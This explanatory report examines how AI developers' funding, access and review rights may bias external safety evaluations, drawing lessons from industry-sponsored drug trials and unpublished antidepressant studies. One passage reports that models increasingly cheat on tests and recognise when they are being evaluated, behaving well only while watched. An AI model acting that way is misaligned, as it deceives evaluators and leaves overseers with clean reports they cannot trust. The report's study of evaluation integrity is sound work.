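# Does developer involvement bias external AI safety evaluations, and which safeguards work?

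## How AI developers take part in external safety evaluations

In an external safety evaluation, an organisation outside the company that built an AI model tests whether the model is dangerous or reviews the company's safety claims. The evaluators might check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Developers use the findings to help decide whether to release a model, and governments have begun to require these evaluations by law. But the developer often pays for the evaluation, chooses the evaluator, controls what the evaluator can see, or reads the report first, which could bias the findings in its favour. Researchers have spent decades measuring how often this happens and which rules prevent it in fields such as drug trials and auditing, but they have barely started to do so in AI.

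Developers' role in external evaluations became a pressing issue in 2026, when AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to independent audits (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal safety controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Each company hires its own, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work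 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

Some states have gone beyond pledges to legislation. Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of major developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, and California has passed laws on verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

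### From model to published report

In a simple example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how well publicly available models do work that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), human testers first work through a large set of tasks, and the time they take sets each task's difficulty score. A model then attempts the same tasks. METR works out how long a task, in human time, the model can complete, and charts the figure alongside those of other models. In the original version of the chart, that length doubled every four months. The new version adds longer and more open-ended tasks. One of them required models to design new AI evaluations,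 and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

Even in a test this simple, someone has to decide which tasks to include, how much time and computing power the model gets, what counts as success, and how much effort to put into elicitation (the prompts, tools and training that bring out what a model can do). The evaluator can make most of these decisions alone when the model is public. Before release, the evaluator needs the developer's permission to access the model.

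Developers can also restrict the testing of publicly available models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study that California's governor requested, notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so testers risk a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a legal protection for independent evaluation.

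### Internal, contracted and independent testing

Bommasani and colleagues distinguish internal testing by the developer (first-party evaluation), contracted testing (second-party), and independent testing by outsiders (third-party). They say independent testers offer a scale and variety that no company team can match, because thousands of people are willing to probe a model. They also argue that people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer give the public more trustworthy assessments.

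Industry uses the term "third-party assessment" more loosely. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, covers three kinds of work: checking or re-running the developer's own tests, examining the model with different methods, and designing specialised tests for the developer's internal use. Under the California scheme, much of this would count as contracted testing. The term's appearance in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, therefore indicates that outsiders took part but reveals little about how independent they were.

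Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding definition in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. They call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests and continue their work over time. An organisation that takes no money from AI companies may still not meet this definition.

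### Six forms of involvement

Developers take part in external evaluations in six main ways, which can occur together or apart.

- The developer pays the evaluator. Some evaluators refuse such money: METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, as Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported.
- The developer selects the evaluator, and usually decides when to bring it in and for how much of the work.
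- The developer grants access. It decides which version of the model the evaluator gets, for how long, and whether the evaluator sees internal workings or only inputs and outputs.
- The developer supplies tools and compute, the computing power that tests consume, often as free credits that it can later withdraw.
- The developer lends staff to the evaluator, or people move between the two. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR.
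- The developer reviews the text before publication, sometimes with a redaction right, a contractual right to remove non-public information.

Disclosing who paid would thus cover only one of the six. Bommasani and colleagues also want the public to know how long and how deep the evaluators' access was, and whether the evaluators faced limits on what they could disclose. They worry that readers will otherwise take a pre-release test as an assurance of safety.

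Access matters even when no money changes hands. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African AI evaluation projects, separating control of the evaluation's design from control of the compute, data, funding and model access. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the framework counts the power to run and continue an evaluation as part of independence. The finding also doesn't show whether dependence on others changed any results. The distinction is still useful because evaluators can have full control over the design and still depend on someone else for the resources to carry it out.

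### Channels, bias and safeguards

An interested party can shift a result through the same seven routes, or channels, in drug trials, audits and AI tests.

| Channel | What an interested party can shift | Hypothetical example in AI safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of the evaluator | Who does the work | A developer rehires the firm whose last report was mild |
| Choice of question | Which risk the study examines | The test covers hacking and leaves out sabotage by the model itself |
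| Design | Model version, tasks, time limits, scoring | The evaluator gets only the version with all safeguards switched on |
| Comparator | The treatment, model or baseline on the other side of the comparison | The report sets the model against top experts, so that it looks weak |
| Conduct | How staff carry out the plan | Staff repeat a test after an alarming result and never after a reassuring one |
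| Reporting | Which results reach readers | The report leaves out the runs in which the model succeeded |
| Interpretation | What the authors conclude from the numbers | "We found no danger" turns into "the model is safe" |

Selective reporting means publishing some studies, outcomes or runs and withholding others because of what they show. The design of an evaluation can also bias it, even when nobody conceals anything. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for testing a model both before and after the developer adds safeguards. The earlier test measures what the model could do for someone who gets round the safeguards, and the later one measures whether the safeguards hold. A developer that offers only the version with safeguards limits what the evaluator can learn.

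Money tends to influence evaluators in several ways at once, including through their hope of working with a developer again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker who worked on both of the state's auditor laws, told a reporter that evaluators speak of being careful because "we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost. Her account is second-hand and doesn't name the evaluators. It is decent evidence that some of them feel this pressure, but it doesn't show what, if anything, they left out.

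Sponsorship bias is a systematic shift in a study's results or conclusions towards what the sponsor wants. The sponsor is the party that pays for the study and gains from a particular result. An AI developer can cause the same kind of shift without paying, for instance through the access it gives evaluators. In both cases, bias is different from random error and from fraud.

Suppose a model with good tools and enough time can complete 50% of a very large pool of hacking tasks, and its developer has set the danger threshold at 45%. If an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random, chance alone will typically move the score about five percentage points up or down (the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05). This random error can help or hurt the developer, and it shrinks as the evaluator adds tasks.

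Now suppose the access agreement caps the length of each attempt, and the cap cuts off slower solutions, so the model completes only 40% of the pool instead of 50%. Testing 10,000 tasks reduces the random error to about half a percentage point, but the result is still ten points too low, which puts it safely below the threshold. More data cannot fix this. The result is biased if the cap was set because it suits the developer, or remains because nobody at the developer has a reason to question it. This can happen without anyone lying, and the person who set the cap may only have wanted to save money. It would be fraud if the evaluator measured 50% and knowingly reported 40%.

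A safeguard is a rule or arrangement meant to close a channel through which a developer could bias an evaluation. If a third party assigns auditors at random, the company under audit can't pick a lenient one. Preregistration, publicly recording a study's methods and main outcome before anyone knows the results, makes selective reporting easier to catch. Pooled funding, in which a separate body distributes money from several companies or a government, makes an evaluator less dependent on any one customer. Each of these safeguards leaves other channels open. For example, a randomly assigned auditor who has only two days of access will still run a limited test.

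### Which result favours the developer

An AI developer usually wants a safety test to produce a negative finding, whereas a drug manufacturer wants an efficacy trial to show that its drug beat the comparator. Under developers' safety policies, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, a model triggers requirements for safeguards and further risk assessment only if it crosses a capability threshold. This logic goes back at least to the tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. An evaluator interviewed in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4* described a threshold based on whether a model could plausibly replicate itself on its own, assuming no human resistance. Developers of more capable models were to scale them up only after evaluators had found them below that threshold, or with some other safety argument.

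This reverses the effect of poor work. Careless measurement in a drug trial tends to blur a real benefit, which costs the sponsor money, so the sponsor has a reason to pay for a sensitive trial. In a safety test the same carelessness tends to hide a real danger. Too little time, weak prompts or a clumsy set of tools will all lower the model's score, and the developer gets a favourable result without having asked for one. (Trials of a drug's side effects share this problem with AI safety tests.)

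Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often share a single access point with a usage cap, and sometimes get days where they used to get weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models also cheat more and increasingly learn to tell when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves well only while watched will still get a clean report. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could end up protecting AI companies more than people.

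On some tests, however, developers want a high score, as drug makers do. Curi notes that parts of today's evaluation practice grew out of efforts to market new models using their scores on coding and mathematics tests.

### Why involvement can improve an evaluation

If weak tests favour the developer, it can act against its own interest by helping evaluators make tests strong enough to find problems. Access is the clearest example. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that many rigorous audits need more than a model's inputs and outputs. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outside assessors may benefit from a version of the model with limited safety training, which would show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Only the developer has such a version. Embedded assessments go further by bringing outside staff into the company, with access to internal systems, documents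 and people. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such assessments in 2026, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Developer involvement also helps with elicitation. A developer's staff have usually spent months with the model and know which prompts and tools it responds to, and an outside evaluator can't learn all of that in a week. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that lab employees are well suited to evaluating what models can do.

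Evaluations can also go wrong through simple mistakes. The Forum says an outside team repeating a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, because small differences in wording or settings can change a score. Repeating tests has also exposed errors in the developers' original work, so developers and outside teams can correct each other. The Forum represents the companies being evaluated and does not report how often any of this happens, but its technical points are credible, and some are unflattering to its own members.

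Access alone proves little, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. A developer can give an evaluator access to its systems but keep control of the questions and the final text, or it can provide the model, documentation and engineers and leave those decisions to the evaluator. Adan and colleagues recommend something close to the second arrangement, in which evaluators have access as well as control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity.

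## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Drug companies pay for most of the trials that decide whether doctors prescribe their products. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds 70% of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Drug trials have strong protections against cheating. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to the drug under test or to a comparator, either a placebo or a rival drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is taking which. If sponsors can shift results under these conditions, they can probably do so in AI testing, where the rules are looser.

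### How often sponsors get the result they want

The broadest summary of the evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. It includes 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. These papers draw on more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo (2021) in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

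The main results are risk ratios, which divide the share of industry studies with a given feature by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature | Risk ratio, industry against other funding | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
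| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60 of every 100 studies without industry money report that the product works, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 of every 100 industry-funded studies do (60 × 1.27 = 76.2). The confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 70 to 82. The 60 is only an example. With 40 instead, the industry figure would be about 51, a gap of 11 rather than 16. If sponsorship caused the whole difference, about one in five favourable industry results (16 of 76) would not have been favourable without industry money.

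*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), an earlier review, reported an odds ratio of 4.05, which looks far larger than the 2017 review's figure. Odds are the ratio of favourable to unfavourable studies, so 60 favourable studies in 100 give odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 4.05 gives about 6.1, which corresponds to 86 favourable studies in 100, ten more than the 2017 review implies. The two reviews drew on different sets of studies, so the gap doesn't show that the bias has shrunk.

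Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. They couldn't combine the 19 papers that measured the size of the reported benefits because the papers reported their data too differently. Their figures therefore show how often sponsors get a favourable result, but not how much sponsors add to a drug's apparent benefit.

The data on harms are largely inconclusive. The interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is consistent with industry studies reporting reassuring side-effect results anywhere from a third less often than other studies to almost three times as often. This limits what we can learn about AI evaluations from drug trials, because testing for side effects is the closest match to testing for dangerous capabilities.

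The last row of the table compares how often conclusions match results in industry studies and in studies with other funding. If they match in 90 of every 100 studies with other funding, a risk ratio of 0.83 means they match in about 75 of every 100 industry studies. The ratio is based on only six papers, and its confidence interval nearly reaches 1, so the true gap could be tiny.

### What the standard checks leave out

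Reviewers judge the quality of a trial with a checklist called a risk-of-bias tool. They ask whether treatments were assigned at random, whether recruiting staff could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and doctors stayed blind to the treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report omits outcomes that the researchers measured. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry studies and others on these points except blinding, where industry studies did better (risk ratio 1.25). Similarly, Lexchin and colleagues found in 2003 that none of the 13 studies that examined methods reported worse methods in industry-funded research.

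So the sponsors' advantage doesn't come from the kind of sloppiness that reviewers look for. The checklist covers whether a trial measured its chosen comparison accurately, but a sponsor who wants a good result can choose the comparison. Sismondo writes that sponsors can choose the comparator, the doses, the patients, the length of the trial, the definition of success, and whether to use a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as cholesterol levels in place of heart attacks. He writes that Merck used most of these techniques in one or another of its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). None of these techniques requires false data. Reviewers also can't apply the checklist to a trial that was never published.

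Sismondo also objects to the word "funding", because drug companies and their subcontractors usually design the trial, run it, analyse the data and draft the article. About 70–75% of the industry's trial spending goes to contract research organisations, firms that run trials for a fee, rather than to independent researchers as grants. A comparison by funder therefore combines several forms of involvement, and the risk ratio of 1.27 can't show which of them matters.

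*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares 409 industry-sponsored trials by funding, authorship and data analysis. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. The share was 92% when at least one author worked in industry and 79% when none did. It was 93% when only industry analysts handled the data and 87% in other trials, a difference that chance could explain.

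Publishing more documents made no clear difference. Trials favoured the sponsor 90% of the time when the protocol was public and 84% when it was not. The figures were 89% with a public statistical analysis plan and 88% without one. These are raw comparisons among famous trials, and a trial can become famous because it succeeded, so the percentages are probably higher than in ordinary research. They still give little reason to hope that publishing a protocol will, by itself, restrain the sponsor who wrote it.

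When the Cochrane review came out, its co-author Lisa Bero complained that reviewers had no standard tool that counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias (Medical Xpress, 2017). Some reviewers have since devised their own methods. *Assessing the risk of ketoacidosis due to sodium-glucose cotransporter (SGLT)-2 inhibitors*, a diabetes meta-analysis, scored each trial on eight features of design, conduct and reporting that earlier work had linked to biased results in industry trials, instead of automatically marking down every industry trial. *Immunomodulators and immunosuppressants for progressive multiple sclerosis* rated an industry-funded trial as high-risk if the funder had control over it, for instance by taking part in the analysis or approving the final text. Both approaches can flag a suspect trial, but neither can show what result a fairer trial would have produced.

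### Rival sponsors and opposite winners

Comparator choice is easiest to see where two companies test the same pair of drugs. Around 2000, several firms sold newer antipsychotics for schizophrenia and ran trials against one another's products. Heres, Davis, Maino and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of these head-to-head trials, 33 of them with company funding. For the 30 company-funded trials with usable abstracts, they replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", hid the doses, and asked two physicians who didn't know the sponsors to judge which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians agreed on the winner every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts it was the sponsor's drug. If a coin toss decided each trial, sponsors' drugs would win 27 or more of the 30 about four times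 in a million.

Eli Lilly makes olanzapine and Janssen makes risperidone. According to Gulf News' *Are drug studies fudged?*, all five of Lilly's trials comparing the two drugs favoured olanzapine, while three of Janssen's four favoured risperidone. Olanzapine can't be both better and worse than risperidone, unless the trials differed in their patients, doses or measures of success. Heres and Leucht checked the full trial reports for such differences, and differences in dose were among the clearest.

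| Drug in the comparator role | Dose with good evidence behind it | What some rivals' trials did | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risperidone | 4–8 mg a day | Allowed up to 12 mg, or left out the 4 mg dose | More side effects, no extra benefit |
| Olanzapine | 20 mg a day | Capped the dose at 15 mg | Less benefit |
| Clozapine, in patients whom other drugs had failed | Up to 600 or even 900 mg a day | Averaged under 400 mg | Less benefit |

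Trials funded by risperidone's manufacturer used doses of 2–6 mg, and lower doses in elderly patients. Trials funded by competitors consistently used higher doses. Heres and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in the earliest trials may not yet have had evidence on the best dose, but researchers in later trials had no such excuse.

Suppose drugs A and B each help 60 of every 100 patients at their best dose, but only 45 at a low dose. The maker of A runs a trial with 200 patients on each drug, giving A at its best dose and B at the low one. About 120 patients improve on A and 90 on B, a much larger gap than chance would normally produce. The maker of B then runs the same trial with the doses swapped and gets the opposite result. Both companies randomised properly, kept everyone blind and reported every patient's result truthfully. A reviewer using the standard checklist would pass both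 trials, and a larger trial would only make each company more certain of its answer.

A trial can also favor drug A by giving patients too much of drug B. If B helps just as many patients at a high dose but gives them tremors, the maker of A can report equal benefit and better tolerability. In AI testing, elicitation is comparable to the dose. A developer could make its new model look no more dangerous than an older one by giving the older model better tools or by eliciting the new model's capabilities less thoroughly.

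Apart from the differences in dose, risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when newer drugs were tested against it, so some patients in those trials may already have tried it without success. Including such patients biases a trial against risperidone, but researchers rarely reported whether they had excluded them.

Several companies also ran non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a drug is not much worse than its comparator. The outcome depends on how much worse the drug is allowed to be. In two of the trials, a drug counted as equivalent if it kept just over 60% of the comparator's effect. If the comparator lowered a symptom score by 20 points, a drug shown to lower it by a little over 12 would count as equivalent.

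The way results were reported could also introduce bias. Some reports described favourable results in detail and unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end. When many patients had left a trial early, authors could either count only those who stayed or use each dropout's last score as their final one, and some emphasised whichever method produced a significant difference. Conference posters on the same trial sometimes had different first authors, which could make one trial look like several.

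Heres and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that sponsors' drugs won than evidence of why they won. The two researchers who searched for sources of bias knew who had sponsored each trial. The team acknowledge that they could not show that any particular dose had changed a result, which would require repeating the trial with the problem removed. They also thought most of the problems were subtle and saw no attempt to mislead.

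Public funding doesn't guarantee a fair dose either. The same dispute arose over CATIE, a large antipsychotic trial with US government funding. Patients on ziprasidone took an average of 112.8 mg a day, 30% below the 160 mg that doctors generally consider equivalent to CATIE's dose of olanzapine, according to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*. Some critics thought this was why olanzapine did better.

Heres and colleagues suggest that the sponsor could ask the competitor to recommend the dose for its own drug, since the competitor knows that drug best. Independent experts could also set the dose, or a regulator could review the protocol before the trial begins. They offer no data on whether any of these safeguards would help. The first is appealing because it gives the decision to the party with the most to lose from a bad dose. AI safety testing rarely has such a party, because no rival company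 is harmed when a developer's model looks safer than it is.

### The same two drugs under different funders

Oostrom estimated how much sponsorship adds to a drug's apparent benefit by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor, whose main competitor was Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded only by Wyeth, and in one of three trials with other funding. Oostrom searched for all such cases in two large collections of double-blind trials, one of antidepressants and one of antipsychotics. The main analysis covers 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment).

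The method is a regression, which in simplified form is:

efficacy of an arm = α + β × sponsored + drug-and-opponent baseline + controls + error

"Sponsored" equals 1 if the drug's manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial and 0 otherwise. Involvement includes paying for the trial, employing an author, or appearing in an author's declared conflicts of interest. Each drug has a separate baseline against each comparison drug, so Oostrom compares trials of Effexor against Prozac only with other trials of Effexor against Prozac. The model also controls for the year of publication and the rating scale. β is then the extra benefit that a drug appears to have when its own manufacturer is involved.

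The comparison of the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo is a simple example of the calculation. In sponsored trials, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% of those on the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without manufacturer sponsorship, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points.

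Across all the pairs, a drug's measured effect was 0.17 standard deviations larger (95% interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27) when its manufacturer paid for the trial. That is about half of the 0.35 standard deviations by which the average arm beat the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial. Manufacturer funding also raised a drug's chance of being the best in its trial by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%. By Oostrom's rough estimate, US regulators would have approved about 10% fewer of these drugs without the funding effect.

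Oostrom attributes most of the sponsorship effect to publication bias, the tendency for disappointing trials to go unpublished. Sponsored arms with better results were more likely to be published, while this link was weak for other arms. Adding 77 unpublished trials to the data cut the sponsorship effect by 20%, but most unpublished trials never become available, so Oostrom had to guess at the rest. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23%, or about one in four, had results in the data. If each known unpublished trial is counted four times, the effect falls by about half. If the whole sample is assumed to be a quarter of all trials, and the missing ones resemble the 77, it falls by about 90%. Oostrom treats this as a back-of-the-envelope exercise with large margins of error. It is reasonable to conclude that publication bias explains most of the effect, but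 the 90% figure depends heavily on unseen trials.

Trial design seems to matter less. Sponsored and unsponsored arms of the same drug pair were similar in dose, length, number of patients and severity of illness. The features Oostrom could observe accounted for 4% of the effect, though the interval is −38% to 45%.

This is only limited evidence against the idea that sponsors win by choosing a weak comparator, because Oostrom compares only trials of the same two drugs, which removes the choice of comparator from the estimate. A separate check found that companies do choose weaker comparators, which were typically 0.13 standard deviations less effective than those in other trials of the same drug. This advantage is in addition to the 0.17. The dose data also record starting or minimum doses, but many of the problems in the antipsychotic trials involved maximum doses. Oostrom measured symptom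 relief, so an excessive dose that mainly caused tremors would barely affect the results.

### Do companies simply back good drugs?

A company about to spend $35 million on a trial has good reason to drop weak drugs first, so its trials should succeed more often than a university's even without bias. This is the main objection to treating sponsors' success as evidence of bias, and it is partly right. Oostrom found that industry funds trials of more effective drugs than governments and academics do.

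The Cochrane figure of 1.27 doesn't refute this objection, because the industry studies and the others tested different products against different comparators. Some unknown part of the gap may reflect good judgement about which drugs to test. A difference in the drugs could produce the same gap even if other funders have no reason to push results in any one direction, so Sismondo is too quick to argue from that premise that bias is the only possible conclusion.

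Comparing trials for only one type of drug or disease helps only a little. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl of 546 trials in five drug classes, in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had a favourable outcome, against 50% of government-sponsored ones. Among trials with a non-profit sponsor, the share was 85% if industry had contributed and 62% if it hadn't. In a set of 136 trials for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, the new treatment did better in 74% of trials with for-profit sponsors and 53% of those with non-profit sponsors. In all these comparisons, companies could still have picked the better drugs within the class. The study of highly cited trials has the same weakness.

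The objection also raises an ethical problem for companies that rely on it. By a common standard, doctors should enrol patients in a randomised trial only if they are unsure which treatment is better. A sponsor that can predict that its drug will do better is assigning half of its patients to a treatment it expects to be worse.

Companies' choice of good drugs to test doesn't easily explain some of the evidence. A good drug would improve a study's results and conclusions alike, yet conclusions disagree with the results more often in industry studies. The antipsychotic trials are even harder to explain this way. If Lilly funded comparisons with risperidone because olanzapine really was superior, Janssen's trials should also have favored olanzapine, but most favored risperidone.

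Oostrom applies the same logic to hundreds of trials, comparing those that tested the same two drugs but had different funders. This cancels out real differences in the drugs' quality. The effect of sponsorship was larger in pairs where industry funded every trial (0.25 standard deviations) than in pairs that included trials without any sponsor (0.16). Oostrom expected this because rival companies would each bias results towards their own drug, while a university would have no reason to favour either. A company's skill at picking good drugs wouldn't produce that pattern.

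Timing could still bias the estimate, because sponsored trials came about four years earlier than unsponsored trials of the same pair. A drug that does well in its early trials by luck is more likely to win approval and then do worse in later trials. Adjusting for the years since approval lowered the estimate to 0.14, and excluding all trials before approval lowered it to 0.15, so this kind of luck explains only a small part of the effect.

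Part of the objection remains, because a company may know which patients respond best to its drug and pay only for trials in those patients. Oostrom found no sign of this in age, sex or severity of illness, but couldn't observe everything, such as how closely doctors watched patients or how willing patients were to take their pills. Ruling it out would require assigning funders to trials at random. A company's private knowledge is also greatest when its drug is new, but the estimate comes mostly from older drugs because few companies or universities test a competitor's new drug.

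### Where the effect is weak or absent

In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was strong for antidepressants (0.22 standard deviations), but for antipsychotics it was 0.09, with an interval that includes zero. In the earlier study, 90% of antipsychotic abstracts had favoured the sponsor. Oostrom's weaker result for antipsychotics may be due to the smaller number of trials. The two studies also used different measures. Oostrom used symptom scores, while the physicians in the earlier study judged the overall message of an abstract, including side effects and choice of words. Perhaps the antipsychotic makers gained more from what they emphasised than from how well patients did on their drugs.

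The estimate also fell to 0.10 when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight. It was much smaller in trials published after 2005, by which time leading journals had begun to require preregistration.

In animal research, the usual pattern can reverse. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that studies without industry money reported larger benefits. The gap remained among studies with blinding and among those that accounted for every animal. Incentives are a plausible explanation. A company uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, so an inflated result costs it money, whereas an academic may find a striking result easier to publish. If so, industry researchers can produce sober estimates when their employer needs accurate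 ones. An AI developer has a similar incentive when it tests a model to find out what it has built, but a different one when it needs a reassuring report to release the model.

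## Unpublished antidepressant trials and the rules on trial registration

Oostrom attributed most of the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drug trials to disappointing studies that never reached a journal, but had to guess how many there were. For some trials, researchers can find out from the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and set out in advance how it will measure and analyse the results. It must later give FDA statisticians the raw data to check. Researchers can compare these records with journal articles to see which trials were never published and which were reported differently.

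### What the regulator saw and what doctors read

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) made this comparison for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The files covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The team recorded whether the FDA had judged each trial positive on its primary outcome, the measurement the protocol named in advance as the main test of the drug. They then looked for a journal article on each trial and contacted the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

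The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%, and all but one of these were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were published with a positive result as their main finding, and only three were published as not positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%, appeared positive.

In each of those 11 trials, the drug had failed to beat the placebo by a statistically significant margin on the primary outcome. The articles instead presented a more successful result as the main one. Nine left out the failed outcome, and two gave it a less prominent place.

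Turner and colleagues also measured how much better the drugs looked as a result. They used an effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' results vary). The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. If patients' scores on a depression scale had a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs' average advantage would be about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 in the journals. The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% across the 12 drugs.

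Unpublished trials and the way journals reported published ones both inflated the apparent effect of antidepressants. In the FDA's data, the trials that reached a journal had an average effect of 0.37, against 0.15 for those that didn't. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the overall figure from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way journal articles reported the rest raised it to 0.41. By this rough estimate, reporting in the published articles accounted for about 40% of the inflation.

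Each drug beat the placebo when the team combined that drug's trials. The team couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Journals' preference for positive results may explain some of the gaps, but someone on the authors' side had to choose the new main results in the 11 rewritten trials. Companies sponsored all 74 trials, so the study measures selective reporting within industry research without comparing it to research with other funding. The team excluded articles that combined several studies, so some of the "unpublished" trials may have appeared there.

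### Why researchers need a denominator

To work out what share of trials succeeded, a researcher needs to know how many were run, but journals include only the published ones. Nobody could have told from the journals alone whether companies had run 51 antidepressant trials, 74 or 200.

If 20 teams test a useless drug, on average one of them will get a statistically significant result by chance. If only that team publishes, every article on the drug will be wrong. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, later a co-author of the antidepressant study, described this worst case in 1979. Researchers then had few ways to estimate how many papers went unpublished, according to *In the Literature* (2009). They have since devised many statistical tests for signs of missing studies in the published ones, but Turner and colleagues knew of none that could reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

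The FDA's file solves the problem because the company has to list the trial and name its primary outcome before anyone knows the result. The list revealed the 23 missing trials, 22 of them unsuccessful, and the FDA's record of the original outcomes revealed 11 other trials that had been rewritten.

Ethics committees hold similar lists, because researchers need their approval before they can enrol patients. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) used the archives of six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada to trace 647 trials with some industry involvement. About a decade after approval, 60% had led to a full journal article. The share was the same whether a company or an academic investigator was formally in charge.

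The FDA's file shows whether a sponsor reported its trial faithfully, but even a complete list of trials doesn't show whether the sponsor chose a design that would favor its drug. The antidepressant study also covered only approved drugs at their approved doses.

Repeating this study with AI safety tests would require a list of all the evaluations that developers had run or commissioned. System cards can't serve as that list, because developers decide what goes into them. The list would also be harder to keep than a list of drug trials. A drug trial needs patients, hospitals and an ethics committee, so people outside the company know it exists. A developer can run some AI evaluations in an afternoon, and rerun them with different settings if it dislikes the first score.

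### Antidepressants approved since 2008

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier analysis for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 38 (51%) | 15 (50%) |
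| Positive according to the journals | 48 of 51 (94%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 36 | 15 |
| – in a journal as not positive | 3 | 7 |
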